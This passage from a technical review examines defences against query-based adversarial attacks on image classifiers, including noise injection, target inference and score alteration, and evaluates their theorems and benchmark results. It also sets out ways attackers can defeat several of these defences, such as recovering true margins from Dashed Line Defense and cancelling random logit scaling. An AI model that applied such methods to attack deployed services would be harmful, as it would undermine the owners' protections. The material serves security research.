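With the full version running, attackers won almost none of the races. This is partly because most attacks had not succeeded within ten steps anyway, as Pang and colleagues acknowledge. Ten steps allow 1,000 queries, half of them decoys in the adaptive attacks, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack typically needed more than 10,000 queries on ImageNet. The scoring also favours AdvMind, because once AdvMind has named the target, the attacker can no longer win, even if the attack later succeeds. When Pang and colleagues counted the two outcomes separately, the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded within the ten steps in a substantial minority of cases.

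When decoys make up 60% or more of the queries on CIFAR-10, AdvMind identifies the attacker's target class only about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Pang and colleagues reply that the attack also fails almost completely at that point, because the attacker's gradient estimates get worse. But a shortage of real queries can't fully explain the attack's failure. With 60% decoys, 40 of the 100 queries in each step are still real, while the attackers who sent 20 queries per step had only 10 real ones and still succeeded about 10% of the time.

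Solicitation may be why the attack fails. When most queries are decoys, the estimated centre probably lies among them, so the service extrapolates its answers to the real probes from the wrong place and returns meaningless scores. If so, an owner who only watched the queries would not have this protection, and attackers could hide their target by sending two and a half times as many queries.

### Attackers outside the model

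AdvMind assumes that one attacker works through one account, and Pang and colleagues leave colluding attackers to future research. Splitting each batch across ten accounts may not help the attacker much, because ten probes could be enough to locate a centre. Opening a new account for every step should work better, since no single account then shows any movement. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* includes attackers who use several accounts in its threat model. *AdvQDet* (2024), another detector of query attacks, assumes that the owner doesn't know which user is the attacker or when the next malicious query will arrive, and may have to store everyone's queries. AdvMind could work on such a pooled history only after something else had picked out the attacker's queries.

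How well AdvMind works also depends on the type of attack. Square Attack doesn't send groups of small probes, and nobody has shown that AdvMind works against it. An untargeted attacker has no fixed class to discover. The label-only version of NES, as Chen and colleagues describe it, starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original while keeping the target label. Because its steps point towards the original image, comparing them with class gradients could mislead AdvMind. The owner hardly needs AdvMind in this case, though, because the service keeps returning the target label. A transfer attacker may leave no queries to analyse.

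Like the stateful detectors, AdvMind does not remove adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues suggest combining it with adversarial training, and they leave for later work the question of how to respond once the target is known.

### Later work on attackers' aims

Independent tests of AdvMind are hard to find. An undated count in Scopus, a citation database, lists 26 citations for Pang and colleagues' paper, and some of the citing papers treat AdvMind as another similarity detector. *Unifying Gradients to Improve Real-World Robustness for Deep Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does so and leaves AdvMind out of its comparisons, although its own defence, like AdvMind, returns answers with misleading gradients. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) also lists AdvMind among detectors and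 tests other defences.

Later research on attackers' aims has mostly studied finished adversarial examples. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) tries to recover the perturbation from an attacked image, then uses it to infer the true class and the part of the image the attacker concentrated on. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) identifies which attack method produced an image, with 84.49% accuracy. Both could help an investigator after an attack, when the wrong label is already known.

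In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) ask how much an attack can reveal about the attacker. They describe an attacker by its knowledge of the model, the changes it can make and its goal, and they prove that for linear models different attackers can produce exactly the same attack. Even an owner who knows two of these things can't in general deduce the third from one attack. AdvMind's problem is easier because it only has to choose the target from a list of classes, but the same ambiguity arises in the toy example, where the gradients are tied. Solicitation gets around the tie by changing what the attacker sees, which an investigator who has only finished attacks can't do.

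Choi and colleagues' method searches for an attacker whose best attacks would match the observed ones. On synthetic linear problems, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but recovered the attacker's objective poorly once the data had four or more dimensions. With quadratic models, whose gradients vary with the input, it recovered the objective almost exactly.

They also tried the step that Pang and colleagues had left open, training models to resist the attacker they had inferred. In most tests, this gave about 90% to 100% of the benefit of knowing the real attacker, even on one dataset where what they inferred about the attacker was almost entirely wrong. That benefit was itself small in most of these tests, and the models were far simpler than an image network. Still, the results suggest that a model's owner can prepare for an attacker's behaviour without identifying the attacker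 correctly.

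## Adding random noise to queries

*Random Noise Defense* (RND), which Qin and colleagues studied in 2021, adds a little Gaussian noise to each incoming image and returns the model's scores for the noisy copy. Unlike AdvMind and the stateful detectors, it doesn't need a record of past queries, and the owner doesn't have to decide which customers to suspect. An honest customer nearly always gets the same label as without the noise. An attacker who compares the scores of two almost identical images sees a difference that may come mostly from the noise.

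The defence takes one line of code and one pass through the network per query, and it works on an already trained model. Randomized smoothing needs much more noise and a vote over many copies of each image.

### Noise level and step length

Without a defence, the attacker estimates a gradient by taking a step of size μ in a random direction $u$ and dividing the change in the margin by μ. Under RND, the estimate becomes

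$$g_{\mu,\nu}(x) = \frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - f(x+\nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u,$$

where ν is the size of the owner's noise, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are fresh random draws, one for each query.

In the toy example, the margin is $2a + b - 1$. Noise of ν = 0.02 gives each answer a standard deviation of about 0.045, and the difference between two answers a standard deviation of about 0.063. Raising $a$ by 0.01 changes the true margin by only 0.02, so a single comparison gives the wrong sign about 38% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

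The attacker can query each point ten times and average the answers. This reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.02, the same as the change they want to measure, so the sign is still wrong about 16% of the time. Alternatively, they can query each point once but raise $a$ by 0.1 instead of 0.01. The margin then changes by 0.2, three times the noise, and the sign is wrong less than once in a thousand comparisons. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of repeats, so a step ten times as long improves the ratio of signal to noise as much as a hundred repeats.

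The ratio ν/μ matters here. The steepness of the margin makes no difference, because doubling the slope would double both the change that the attacker wants to see and the noise that hides it.

### What the theorems establish

Qin and colleagues prove three theorems in which this ratio appears. Theorem 1 covers attackers who estimate gradients. It assumes that the margin never changes faster than $L_0$ per unit of distance. If the attacker takes $Q+1$ steps under an ℓ2 budget $R$, then the average squared length of the gradient at the points they visit is at most

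$$\frac{2L_0^{5/2}R^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{(Q+1)^{1/2}\tau^{1/2}}\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}+\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values. The gradient is that of the blurred margin, which is the margin averaged over both the owner's noise and the attacker's random steps. The error that the attacker accepts from blurring with these random steps is τ. When the gradient is small, the attacker has reached a point where small changes no longer help much, so the theorem puts an upper limit on how long the attack can take to get there.

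The number of queries needed to guarantee a given result grows with the square of the bracket. The bracket is about 0.71 without noise and 2.71 with ν = 0.02 and a step of 0.01, so the noise makes the number of queries needed about 15 times as large. With the same noise and a step of 0.001, that number is about 860 times as large as without noise.

Theorem 2 extends this to attackers who use EOT, sending each query $M$ times and averaging the answers. It also assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate. One part of the error bound is proportional to $\nu^2/(\mu^2 M)$, so it shrinks as $M$ grows. Another part, proportional to $d^3\nu^4/\mu^2$, remains however large $M$ becomes, and Qin and colleagues infer that averaging has only a limited benefit for the attacker.

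That inference doesn't hold. An attacker who can repeat queries without limit learns the exact values of $f_\nu$, the margin averaged over the owner's noise. Averaging cannot make a function steeper, so the limit $L_0$ on the original margin's steepness also applies to $f_\nu$. Estimating the gradient of $f_\nu$ is therefore no harder than attacking an undefended model with the same limit. The part of the bound that remains comes from the method of proof.

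Theorem 3 covers random search. If $h(x) = f(x+\mu u) - f(x)$ is the true change in the margin, the probability that noise reverses its sign is at most

$$\frac{2L_0\,\nu\sqrt d}{|h(x)|}.$$

The change $h(x)$ grows roughly in proportion to μ over short distances, so the ratio ν/μ appears here too. In the toy example, $L_0$ is √5. For the step of 0.1, the limit is 63% and the true probability is below 0.1%. For the step of 0.01, the limit is 632% and the true probability is about 38%.

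All three results are upper bounds on the harm that noise does to the attacker. A defence that did nothing would satisfy them as well. A theorem by Nguyen and colleagues is more informative, because it leads to an estimate of how often the attacker goes wrong. When the margin is roughly linear and the attacker takes a Gaussian step, noise reverses the sign with probability

$$\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\sqrt2\,\frac{\nu}{\mu}\right).$$

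(The paper writes it with variances and claims only that the probability rises with an expression of this kind.) With ν = 0.02, the attacker misjudges about 9% of steps of size 0.1, 39% of steps of size 0.01 and 49% of steps of size 0.001. No amount of noise raises this above 50%, because at that point the attacker is guessing.

### Why attackers can't keep lengthening their steps

The toy margin has the same slope everywhere, so the attacker can measure it as accurately with a long step as with a short one. A real network's slope varies, and a long step gives its average over the distance covered. That distance is greater than μ suggests, because a random step changes every pixel value at once. On CIFAR-10, a step with μ = 0.05 has an ℓ2 length of about 2.8, the same as a perturbation that uses the entire ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on every pixel value. The attacker would be choosing a direction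 from the average slope over a distance as long as the whole attack.

Qin and colleagues measured this drawback on an Inception v3 network for ImageNet. Lengthening the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandit from 5.0% to 25.7%. The detailed results in *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) indicate that the network had no defence in this test, so the longer step alone caused the increase. In Square Attack, the share of pixels that the first squares cover corresponds to the step length, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries.

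With steps of up to about 0.01, though, the attacker gains much more than they lose. The table gives failure rates in per cent with noise of 0.02, for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and the Inception network on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, step 0.0001 | CIFAR-10, step 0.001 | CIFAR-10, step 0.01 | ImageNet, step 0.0001 | ImageNet, step 0.001 | ImageNet, step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 68.8 | 48.4 | 6 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 31.3 |
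| ZO-signSGD | 70.2 | 49.3 | 10 | 86.5 | 82.5 | 37.3 |
| Bandit | 76.8 | 69.6 | 62.2 | 72.3 | 68.4 | 60.4 |

The same noise stops two thirds of NES attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker takes short steps, but almost none when the steps are longer. Longer steps help Bandit much less. NES and ZO-signSGD average over 30 random directions before each step on CIFAR-10, and 60 on ImageNet, which also averages out some of the noise. Bandit uses far fewer queries per step, which may be why it stays vulnerable to the noise.

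An owner can respond by adding more noise. At ν = 0.05, an attacker needs steps as long as the whole perturbation budget to match the noise. But more noise lowers clean accuracy. Even at ν = 0.02, the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.6% to 93.6%.

### Repeating the same query

Qin and colleagues kept the noise at 0.02 in their main tests of EOT and first let the query budget grow with the number of repeats. Ten repeats lowered the failure rate of NES from 48.4% to 34.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 69.1% on ImageNet. Twenty repeats lowered the CIFAR-10 figure only to 32.7%, while the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 1,448 to 6,342. Qin and colleagues conclude that EOT has a limited effect on their defence.

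These attackers used a step of 0.001, one twentieth of the noise. In the toy example, that step would need about 1,000 repeats before the change in the margin matched the noise, so 20 repeats are a weak test. Using a step of 0.01 with no repeats cut the attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 to 6%. Qin and colleagues also combined the larger step with repeats on ImageNet, where NES with a step of 0.01 and 15 repeats failed on 22.4% of images.

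They then fixed the budget at 10,000 queries, so each repeat left the attacker with fewer steps. For NES on ImageNet, ten repeats raised the failure rate slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%. ECO also did worse with repeats on both datasets. But averaging over repeats cut Square Attack's failure rate by more than half, from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. SignHunter also improved on both datasets.

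Square Attack normally needs only about a hundred queries, which leaves plenty for repeating queries and averaging the answers. Averaging also fixes a weakness of random search, which can reject good changes after one lucky answer. Suppose the toy attacker is at a true margin of 0.5, but noise makes the answer 0.40, which they store as the best so far. Lowering $b$ by 0.05 would reduce the true margin to 0.45, but the noisy answer will usually be above 0.40, so the attacker discards a good change. They will keep discarding good changes until one returns an answer below 0.40.

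Later tests by Nguyen and colleagues show a larger effect. They ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with noise added to its input. The model classified 48.8% of images correctly when the attack did not repeat queries. It classified 13.3% correctly when the attack repeated each query ten times within the same budget, although the noise was apparently slightly stronger in that test. With ten repeats, a VGG19 network classified only 3.2% correctly. At Clarifai's old price, 10,000 queries cost $24.

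### Noise with and without a tougher model

The owner can add more noise without losing much clean accuracy by first training the model on noisy images. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs on images with added Gaussian noise, and used a published model of the same kind for ImageNet. This let them raise ν from 0.02 to 0.05. Adversarially trained models also tolerated the larger amount of noise.

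The next table compares these combinations. Each attack used the step length and number of repeats (up to ten) that worked best for it. All entries are percentages. The first seven rows show failure rates, and the last row shows the model's robust accuracy against the most successful single attack, calculated by multiplying the lowest failure rate in each column by clean accuracy.

| | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, noise and fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, noise and adversarial training | ImageNet, noise | ImageNet, noise and fine-tuning | ImageNet, adversarial training | ImageNet, noise and adversarial training |
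|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 5 | 51.6 | 80.7 | 84.2 | 24.5 | 42.1 | 72.4 | 86.4 |
| ZO-signSGD | 14.3 | 73.0 | 86.2 | 92.3 | 33.0 | 56.3 | 81.5 | 87.0 |
| Bandit | 47.8 | 84.1 | 62.3 | 89.1 | 53.6 | 60.3 | 41.6 | 81.0 |
| SignHunter | 22.6 | 40.7 | 47.6 | 73.7 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 28.9 | 63.2 |
| Square | 11.6 | 37.8 | 49.9 | 73.0 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 38.6 |
| SimBA (ℓ2) | 54.9 | 86.3 | 63.5 | 91.2 | 61.2 | 76.2 | 65.1 | 95.3 |
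| ECO | 68.8 | 87.2 | 48.4 | 91.1 | 54.0 | 70.2 | 20.0 | 86.5 |
| Clean accuracy | 93.6 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 87.4 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 61.6 | 58.2 |
| Lowest robust accuracy | 5 | 35 | 43 | 64 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 22 |

Noise alone is a poor defence if the attacker can choose the method. The attacker can use NES on CIFAR-10 or Square Attack on ImageNet and succeed on about nine in ten images or more. Noise does beat adversarial training by a wide margin against ECO on both datasets, and it also beats it against Bandit and SignHunter on ImageNet.

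Fine-tuning helps a great deal on CIFAR-10, though not always because it lets the model tolerate more noise. A fine-tuned model without noise at query time stopped 40.7% of NES attacks, and adding noise raised this only to 51.6%. Against Square Attack, most of the protection came from the noise, which raised the share of attacks stopped from 6.1% to 37.8%. On ImageNet, fine-tuning without noise gave almost no protection against either attack.

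The ImageNet result for noise with fine-tuning is the best support for Qin and colleagues' view that owners don't need adversarial training against query attacks. Both defences have a lowest robust accuracy of about 10%, but noise with fine-tuning keeps almost ten points more clean accuracy. The comparison puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because the supplementary materials confirm that its model was trained with an ℓ∞ budget less than a third of the attackers'. On CIFAR-10, where the two budgets were probably closer, adversarial training did better.

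Combining noise with adversarial training worked better against all seven attacks than either defence alone. It also worked better against all seven than *parametric noise injection*, a 2019 method that adds trainable noise inside the network during adversarial training. The two methods had almost the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Parametric noise injection did better than noise with fine-tuning against four attacks, including Square Attack, which it stopped 61.2% of the time.

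These figures are hard to interpret because a noisy model can give different answers to the same image. Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful once the margin falls below zero, which a single unlucky draw of the noise can cause. Half of the successful Bandit attacks on the noisy VGG-16 network, with a step of 0.001, took 21 queries or fewer, compared with 52 on the undefended network. Bandit apparently either succeeded almost at once, in some cases perhaps by luck, or got stuck. Nguyen and colleagues use a stricter definition and count an image as adversarial only if the model's average score is highest for a wrong class. The looser definition suits a model owner who would be harmed by even one wrong answer.

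### Small noise against attackers who see only labels

Byun, Go and Kim (2021) proposed the same defence in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, calling it *Small Noise Defense*. They mostly used less noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.001. At 0.01, a ResNet-50 lost less than one point of clean accuracy on ImageNet, and a small ResNet-20 lost 0.8 points on CIFAR-10. At 0.02, the losses were 2.2 and 3.8 points.

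On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and up to 20,000 queries per image, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 87.9% to 29.5% with noise of 0.001 and to 10.0% with noise of 0.01. Three of the six attacks used only the model's predicted labels. The success rate of one of these, HopSkipJump, fell from 99.6% to 8.4% with noise of 0.01.

Noise works well against such attackers because most of their queries are near the boundary between two classes. Byun and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 changed the predicted label for 2.1% of ordinary test images, but for about 25% of the images sent by four label-only attacks. Even noise of 0.001 changed 22% of the labels the attackers received, compared with 0.2% of those for ordinary images. An attacker who searches for the boundary by repeated halving will therefore often choose the wrong half and misplace the boundary.

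HopSkipJump succeeded on far more images, 36.0%, against the adversarially trained model in the same test, mostly because that model already misclassified many of them before the attack. Byun and colleagues had chosen images that the undefended model classified correctly, and their results for another attack imply that the adversarially trained model got about 26% of them wrong from the start. If the tests of both attacks used the same images, HopSkipJump caused errors on only about 10%, compared with about 7% for the noisy model. The noisy model still classified far more images correctly overall because its clean accuracy was higher.

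Qin and colleagues cite an early version of Byun and colleagues' work and say it overestimates how well small noise defends, because it did not consider attackers who take longer steps. They are right about NES on CIFAR-10, which never failed when the noise and the step were both 0.01. ZO-signSGD failed on 3% of images, and Square Attack with large squares on 4%. But Bandit still failed on 58%, and it is the only one of these four attacks that Byun and colleagues had tested. Byun and colleagues had also considered longer steps and argued that they would make the gradient estimate worse, but did not check how much.

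Byun and colleagues did test repeated queries. Against noise of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump with a total of 10,000 queries succeeded on 22.7% of images without repeats and 18.2% when it repeated each query five times and took the most common label. Byun and colleagues emphasise this result, but repeats helped the attack when the query budget was larger. At 200,000 queries, it succeeded on 31.0% of images without repeats and 46.6% with twenty. That many queries would have cost about 300 dollars at Google's 2019 price, so the noise had made the attack expensive, but its success rate was still rising when the test ended. On ImageNet, SimBA-DCT, a version of SimBA that works with low frequencies, and Bandit had success rates of around 10% with ten repeats, even with 200,000 queries.

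Byun and colleagues give another reason to doubt that averaging works. For a curved function, the average answer to noisy copies of an image differs from the answer to the image itself. Their example is $F(x) = x^Tx$, for which the average is too high by $d\sigma^2$, where σ is the size of the noise. For an ImageNet picture and noise of 0.01, the error is about 15. But it is the same at every point, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from another, and the gradient is unaffected. For other functions the error varies from point to point, but an attacker who averages still moves towards images that fool the noisy system on average, and the noisy system is the one they want to fool.

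### Noise and randomness inside the network

Nguyen and colleagues add the noise to the output of one or more hidden layers instead of the image. The estimate of how often the attacker goes wrong then has one more factor:

$$\frac1\pi\arctan\left(\sqrt2\,\frac{\nu}{\mu}\cdot\frac{\|\nabla_h f\|}{\|\nabla_x f\|}\right),$$

where $\nabla_h f$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the hidden values and $\nabla_x f$ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The same noise confuses the attacker more at a layer where the margin is more sensitive to it.

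Sensitivity to noise is no advantage by itself, because it also lowers clean accuracy. If the toy network first computes $h = 2a + b$ and then subtracts 1, noise of 0.045 on $h$ has the same effect on the margin as noise of 0.02 on each pixel. In a deeper network, the choice of layer can matter because noise affects some images more than others. The best layer is one where the noise mainly affects images with large margins, whose labels it is less likely to change. Nguyen and colleagues found that deeper layers of a VGG19 network came closer to this than the input did. They also found that the ratio of the two gradients grew after one step towards an adversarial example, so the noise may hinder the attack more as it proceeds.

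They compared noise on features with noise on inputs, adjusting both so that they reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount. The advantage of noisy features depended heavily on the network. Under Square Attack with 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10, a VGG19 network whose clean accuracy the noise had lowered by about two points classified 58.4% of images correctly with noisy features and 27.1% with noisy inputs. For a vision transformer, the figures were 62.7% and 61.2%. On ImageNet, most differences were two or three points, and noisy inputs worked better for the ResNet-50 at the smaller noise level.

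Feature noise also protected better than input noise against repeated queries, but the protection was still weak. In the VGG19 test with ten repeats, 23.1% of images were still classified correctly with feature noise, compared with 3.2% with input noise. Input noise did better on the same network against a label-only attack called SignFlip, leaving 86.0% correct compared with 76.5% for feature noise.

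A defence can also randomize the network itself instead of adding noise. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, changed the structure of a vision transformer slightly for every query. Such a network cuts an image into patches, labels each patch with its position and then computes attention, which determines how much information each patch takes from the others. Gu and colleagues tried swapping the position labels of a few patches, dropping some patches, and leaving out some of the numbers the network uses to compute attention. The last two also save a little computation.

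With swapped labels, a small vision transformer kept its clean accuracy of 81.4%, and Square Attack failed on 92.6% of images. With ordinary input noise, the attack failed on 72.0% at nearly the same clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues call the 92.6% a robust accuracy, but robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Multiplying 92.6% by the clean accuracy gives about 75%, which is still high. On a smaller transformer, the attack failed on 64.2% of images with swapped labels and on 72.2% when the owner instead added noise inside the network, which slightly lowered clean accuracy.

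However, the test was short, with Square Attack limited to a budget of 0.03 and 100 iterations. That was enough to break nearly every image on the undefended network, but it gave an attacker little chance to recover from misleading answers. Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. They dismiss repeated queries with an argument similar to Byun and colleagues', without testing them. An attacker can still estimate the average scores of a network with a random structure by repeating queries. Given how much averaging helped Square Attack against noise on inputs and features, the defence probably wouldn't maintain its 92.6% against an attacker who used it.

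### A slower search for the same adversarial examples

Noise of this size makes adversarial examples harder to find but removes few of them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if noise leaves the average scores unchanged, every adversarial example for the original model also fools the randomised one. This condition holds only approximately for real networks, and a lot of noise can remove some adversarial examples, as randomized smoothing does. Noise of 0.01 or 0.02 should have only a slight effect. Byun and colleagues accept that their noise is too small to stop white-box attacks and don't expect it to stop transfer attacks either.

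They tested Subspace Attack, which lies between a transfer attack and a query attack. It takes promising directions from substitute models and uses queries to choose among them. Excluding images that the model got wrong from the start, it succeeded on every ImageNet image without a defence and on 59.6% with noise of 0.01. The attack reached that rate within 5,000 queries and made no further progress up to 20,000. Presumably, the substitutes supplied most of the useful information and the noisy answers added little.

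The same attack succeeded 55.6% of the time against an adversarially trained model, and 16.4% of the time when noise was added. Adversarial training leaves fewer adversarial examples to find, and noise makes the remaining ones take longer to find, which is probably why the two defences combine so well here and in Qin and colleagues' table. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same pattern with feature noise on CIFAR-10. Under Square Attack with 1,000 queries, accuracy was 32.5% with adversarial training, 37.6% with noise and 77.8% with both. The gain from noise in such combinations depends on the number of queries, so part of it is likely to disappear against an attacker who can make more of them.

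Noise also makes the service slightly worse for customers, and more careful engineering cannot entirely prevent this. At a noise level of 0.01, about one in fifty ordinary CIFAR-10 images gets a different label because of the noise, and the same image can get different labels when it is submitted twice. Newer defences try to avoid this by leaving the image alone and changing only the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), for example, randomises the model's outputs. Work on these defences still refers to *Random Noise Defense* and randomised features, and Javeri and colleagues cite both in 2026. In the same year, Fu and colleagues retested input noise and compared it with a defence that always preserves the predicted label.

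## Altering the scores that the model returns

Adding noise to an image changes the scores only indirectly, and sometimes it changes the label too. The owner can avoid this by running the model on the original image and altering the scores before returning them. Customers who use only the label won't notice, but attackers who compare scores may change the image in the wrong direction.

### A margin that rises when it should fall

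Most search attackers keep a change only if it lowers the reported margin. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, turn this rule against them. (This Chen is neither the first author of *ZOO* nor that of the 2019 detector.) Their defence, AAA, divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope inside each one. If the true margin is $l$ and the midpoint of its interval is $c$, the linear version of AAA reports

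$$l_{\text{linear}} = c - \alpha\,(l - c).$$

The margins here are differences between *logits*, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. With the default values τ = 6 and α = 1, the first interval runs from 0 to 6, with its midpoint at 3. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2, so they discard a good change. If they raise it from 4 to 5, the reported margin falls and they keep a bad change. They end up near a true margin of 6, where the reported margin is close to zero, and can succeed from there only with a single change that takes the true margin below zero. The label stays the same because a positive margin is always reported as positive.

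The owner still has to find a set of scores with the chosen margin. AAA adjusts the logits in 100 small optimisation steps, which also keep the top class's probability close to a realistic value. These steps raised the time per CIFAR-10 image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds.

Square Attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, reduced the robust accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 39.4% after 100 queries and 0.1% after 2,500. With linear AAA, robust accuracy fell only from 81.4% after 100 queries to 80.6% after 2,500. After 2,500 queries, robust accuracy was 67.4% for an adversarially trained network and 49.2% for a network with input noise.

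Attackers who know about the linear version can simply reverse their rule and keep changes that raise the reported margin. Chen and colleagues found that this cut robust accuracy from 81.4% to 57.3% within 100 queries. They therefore proposed a second version, which reports

$$l_{\text{sine}} = l - \alpha\tau \sin\!\big(2\pi (l - c)/\tau\big).$$

With τ = 6 and α = 0.7, as the true margin shrinks, the reported margin first falls from 6 to about 0.2 at a true margin of 4.3. It then rises to about 5.8 at a true margin of 1.7, before falling to zero at the boundary. Neither the attacker's ordinary rule nor the reversed rule therefore works all the way to the boundary. In Chen and colleagues' tests, robust accuracy stayed between 76% and 78% whether the attacker used the ordinary rule, the reversed rule or a mixture, but these tests again allowed only 100 queries.

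### Attackers who change direction

Two groups later beat the sine version with the same idea. The attacker lowers the reported margin until several attempts in a row fail, then tries to raise it, and switches back when that stops working. In the example, an attacker stuck at a true margin of 4.3 climbs to the peak at 1.7 and then descends to the boundary. They may also climb back the way they came, which is probably one reason the attack takes so many queries.

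Fu and colleagues tested this with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries on 1,000 ImageNet images that the models classified correctly, so the accuracies they report are attack failure rates. On a RegNet network, changing direction cut the sine version's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% and the linear version's from 79.9% to 17.5%. The other group's paper, *Random Logit Scaling*, calls the method the Pendulum attack. On CIFAR-10, the Pendulum attack raised Square Attack's success rate against the sine version from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115, so a test of 100 queries could hardly have revealed the weakness. At Google's 2019 price, 2,946 queries would cost about $4.40.

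### A broken line

*Dashed Line Defense*, which Fu and colleagues designed to withstand such attackers, replaces the smooth curve with two sloping lines and jumps between them. If $b$ is the lower end of the interval, the reported margin is one of

$$l_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(l-b), \qquad l_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h\,(l-b).$$

The true margin determines which line applies. The interval is divided into narrow strips, which alternated between the two lines in the main tests. With τ = 6 and $h$ = 0.3, each strip is 0.12 wide. Three images with true margins of 4.90, 4.75 and 4.65 get reported margins of 5.23, 0.38 and 5.06. An attacker who wants a low value accepts the second image. Every image in the interval with a lower true margin then looks worse, because the lower line rises as the true margin falls and the upper line is higher still. An attacker who wants a high value gets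 stuck on the upper line in the same way.

The table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, that any of four versions of Square Attack achieved against each defence.

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet | MaxViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| AAA, linear | 22.2 | 17.5 | 40.6 |
| AAA, sine | 36.8 | 41.5 | 56.3 |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 53.1 | 53.8 | 73.0 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 60.9 | 66.3 | 81.4 |

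The most successful attack on Dashed Line Defense used simulated annealing, which accepts many bad changes at first and fewer later. It left 66.3% of images correctly classified by the defended network. But annealing was weak even against the undefended RegNet, where it left 61.5% correctly classified, compared with 3.1% for ordinary Square Attack. The defended network's high accuracy may therefore be due more to the weak attack than to the defence.

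Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the ordinary attack's chances, for a version of the defence that picks a line at random. If the true margin starts at τ or more and no step changes it by as much as ε, the attack succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the upper line. For τ = 6, ε = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.5, this is one in 2,048. Yet ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 23.6% of the RegNet images, so these assumptions must often fail in practice. Against attackers who change direction, a second theorem guarantees only that they will have to do so about five times on average in this example.

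Attackers can also undo the alteration, which is a more serious problem. In the first interval, the upper line never goes below 1.8 and the lower line never goes above it, so an attacker can tell which line a reported margin came from. An attacker who sees 5.23 can subtract 1.8 and divide by 0.7 to recover the true margin of 4.90. The same method works in every interval, and the attacker needs to know only τ and $h$, not the positions of the strips. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can calculate the reported margin by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the top two. Fu and colleagues did not test this attack. It should leave the model undefended unless τ and $h$ stay secret, and an attacker could probably estimate both from a set of answers. The linear version of AAA has the same weakness, but the sine version is harder to undo because up to three true margins share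 one reported value.

### Random scores

An owner can also randomise the scores. *Boundary Defense*, from 2022, adds Gaussian noise to the logits. The noise can change the predicted label when the top two logits are close. In the tests in *Random Logit Scaling*, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2.2 points. Repeating queries helps the attacker here, as it does against input noise. With ten repeats per query and ten times as many queries in total, Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network rose from 56.5% to 69.9%.

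Random logit scaling preserves the label by multiplying all the logits by the same random positive number $m$, drawn afresh for each query. The ratio between two classes' probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m.$$

If two classes have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the service returns about 55% and 45% when $m$ is 0.5, and 88% and 12% when $m$ is 5. With $m$ between 0.5 and 10, Square Attack's success rate in the same test was 40.5% without repeats and 55.5% with ten repeats. With $m$ between 0.5 and 1,000, it was only 42.5% even with ten repeats. But about 99% of the numbers in that wider range are above 10, so the top class nearly always gets a probability close to 100%, and customers learn little more from the scores than from the label.

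Averaging is a clumsy way to attack this defence, because an attacker can cancel the random factor by using ratios of the gaps between logits. Suppose three classes have logits of 4, 3 and 1. The gap between the first and second is a third of the gap between the first and third, and this stays true if the owner multiplies all three logits by 7. The attacker can try to lower this ratio instead of the margin, since the ratio also reaches zero at the boundary. AutoAttack already includes a white-box attack with a loss of this kind. The paper assumes that the service returns the scaled logits, which makes the ratio easy to calculate, but its adaptive tests only average repeated answers. If the service returns probabilities with enough digits, the attacker can take their logarithms and then calculate the same ratio.

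### Bending the gradient

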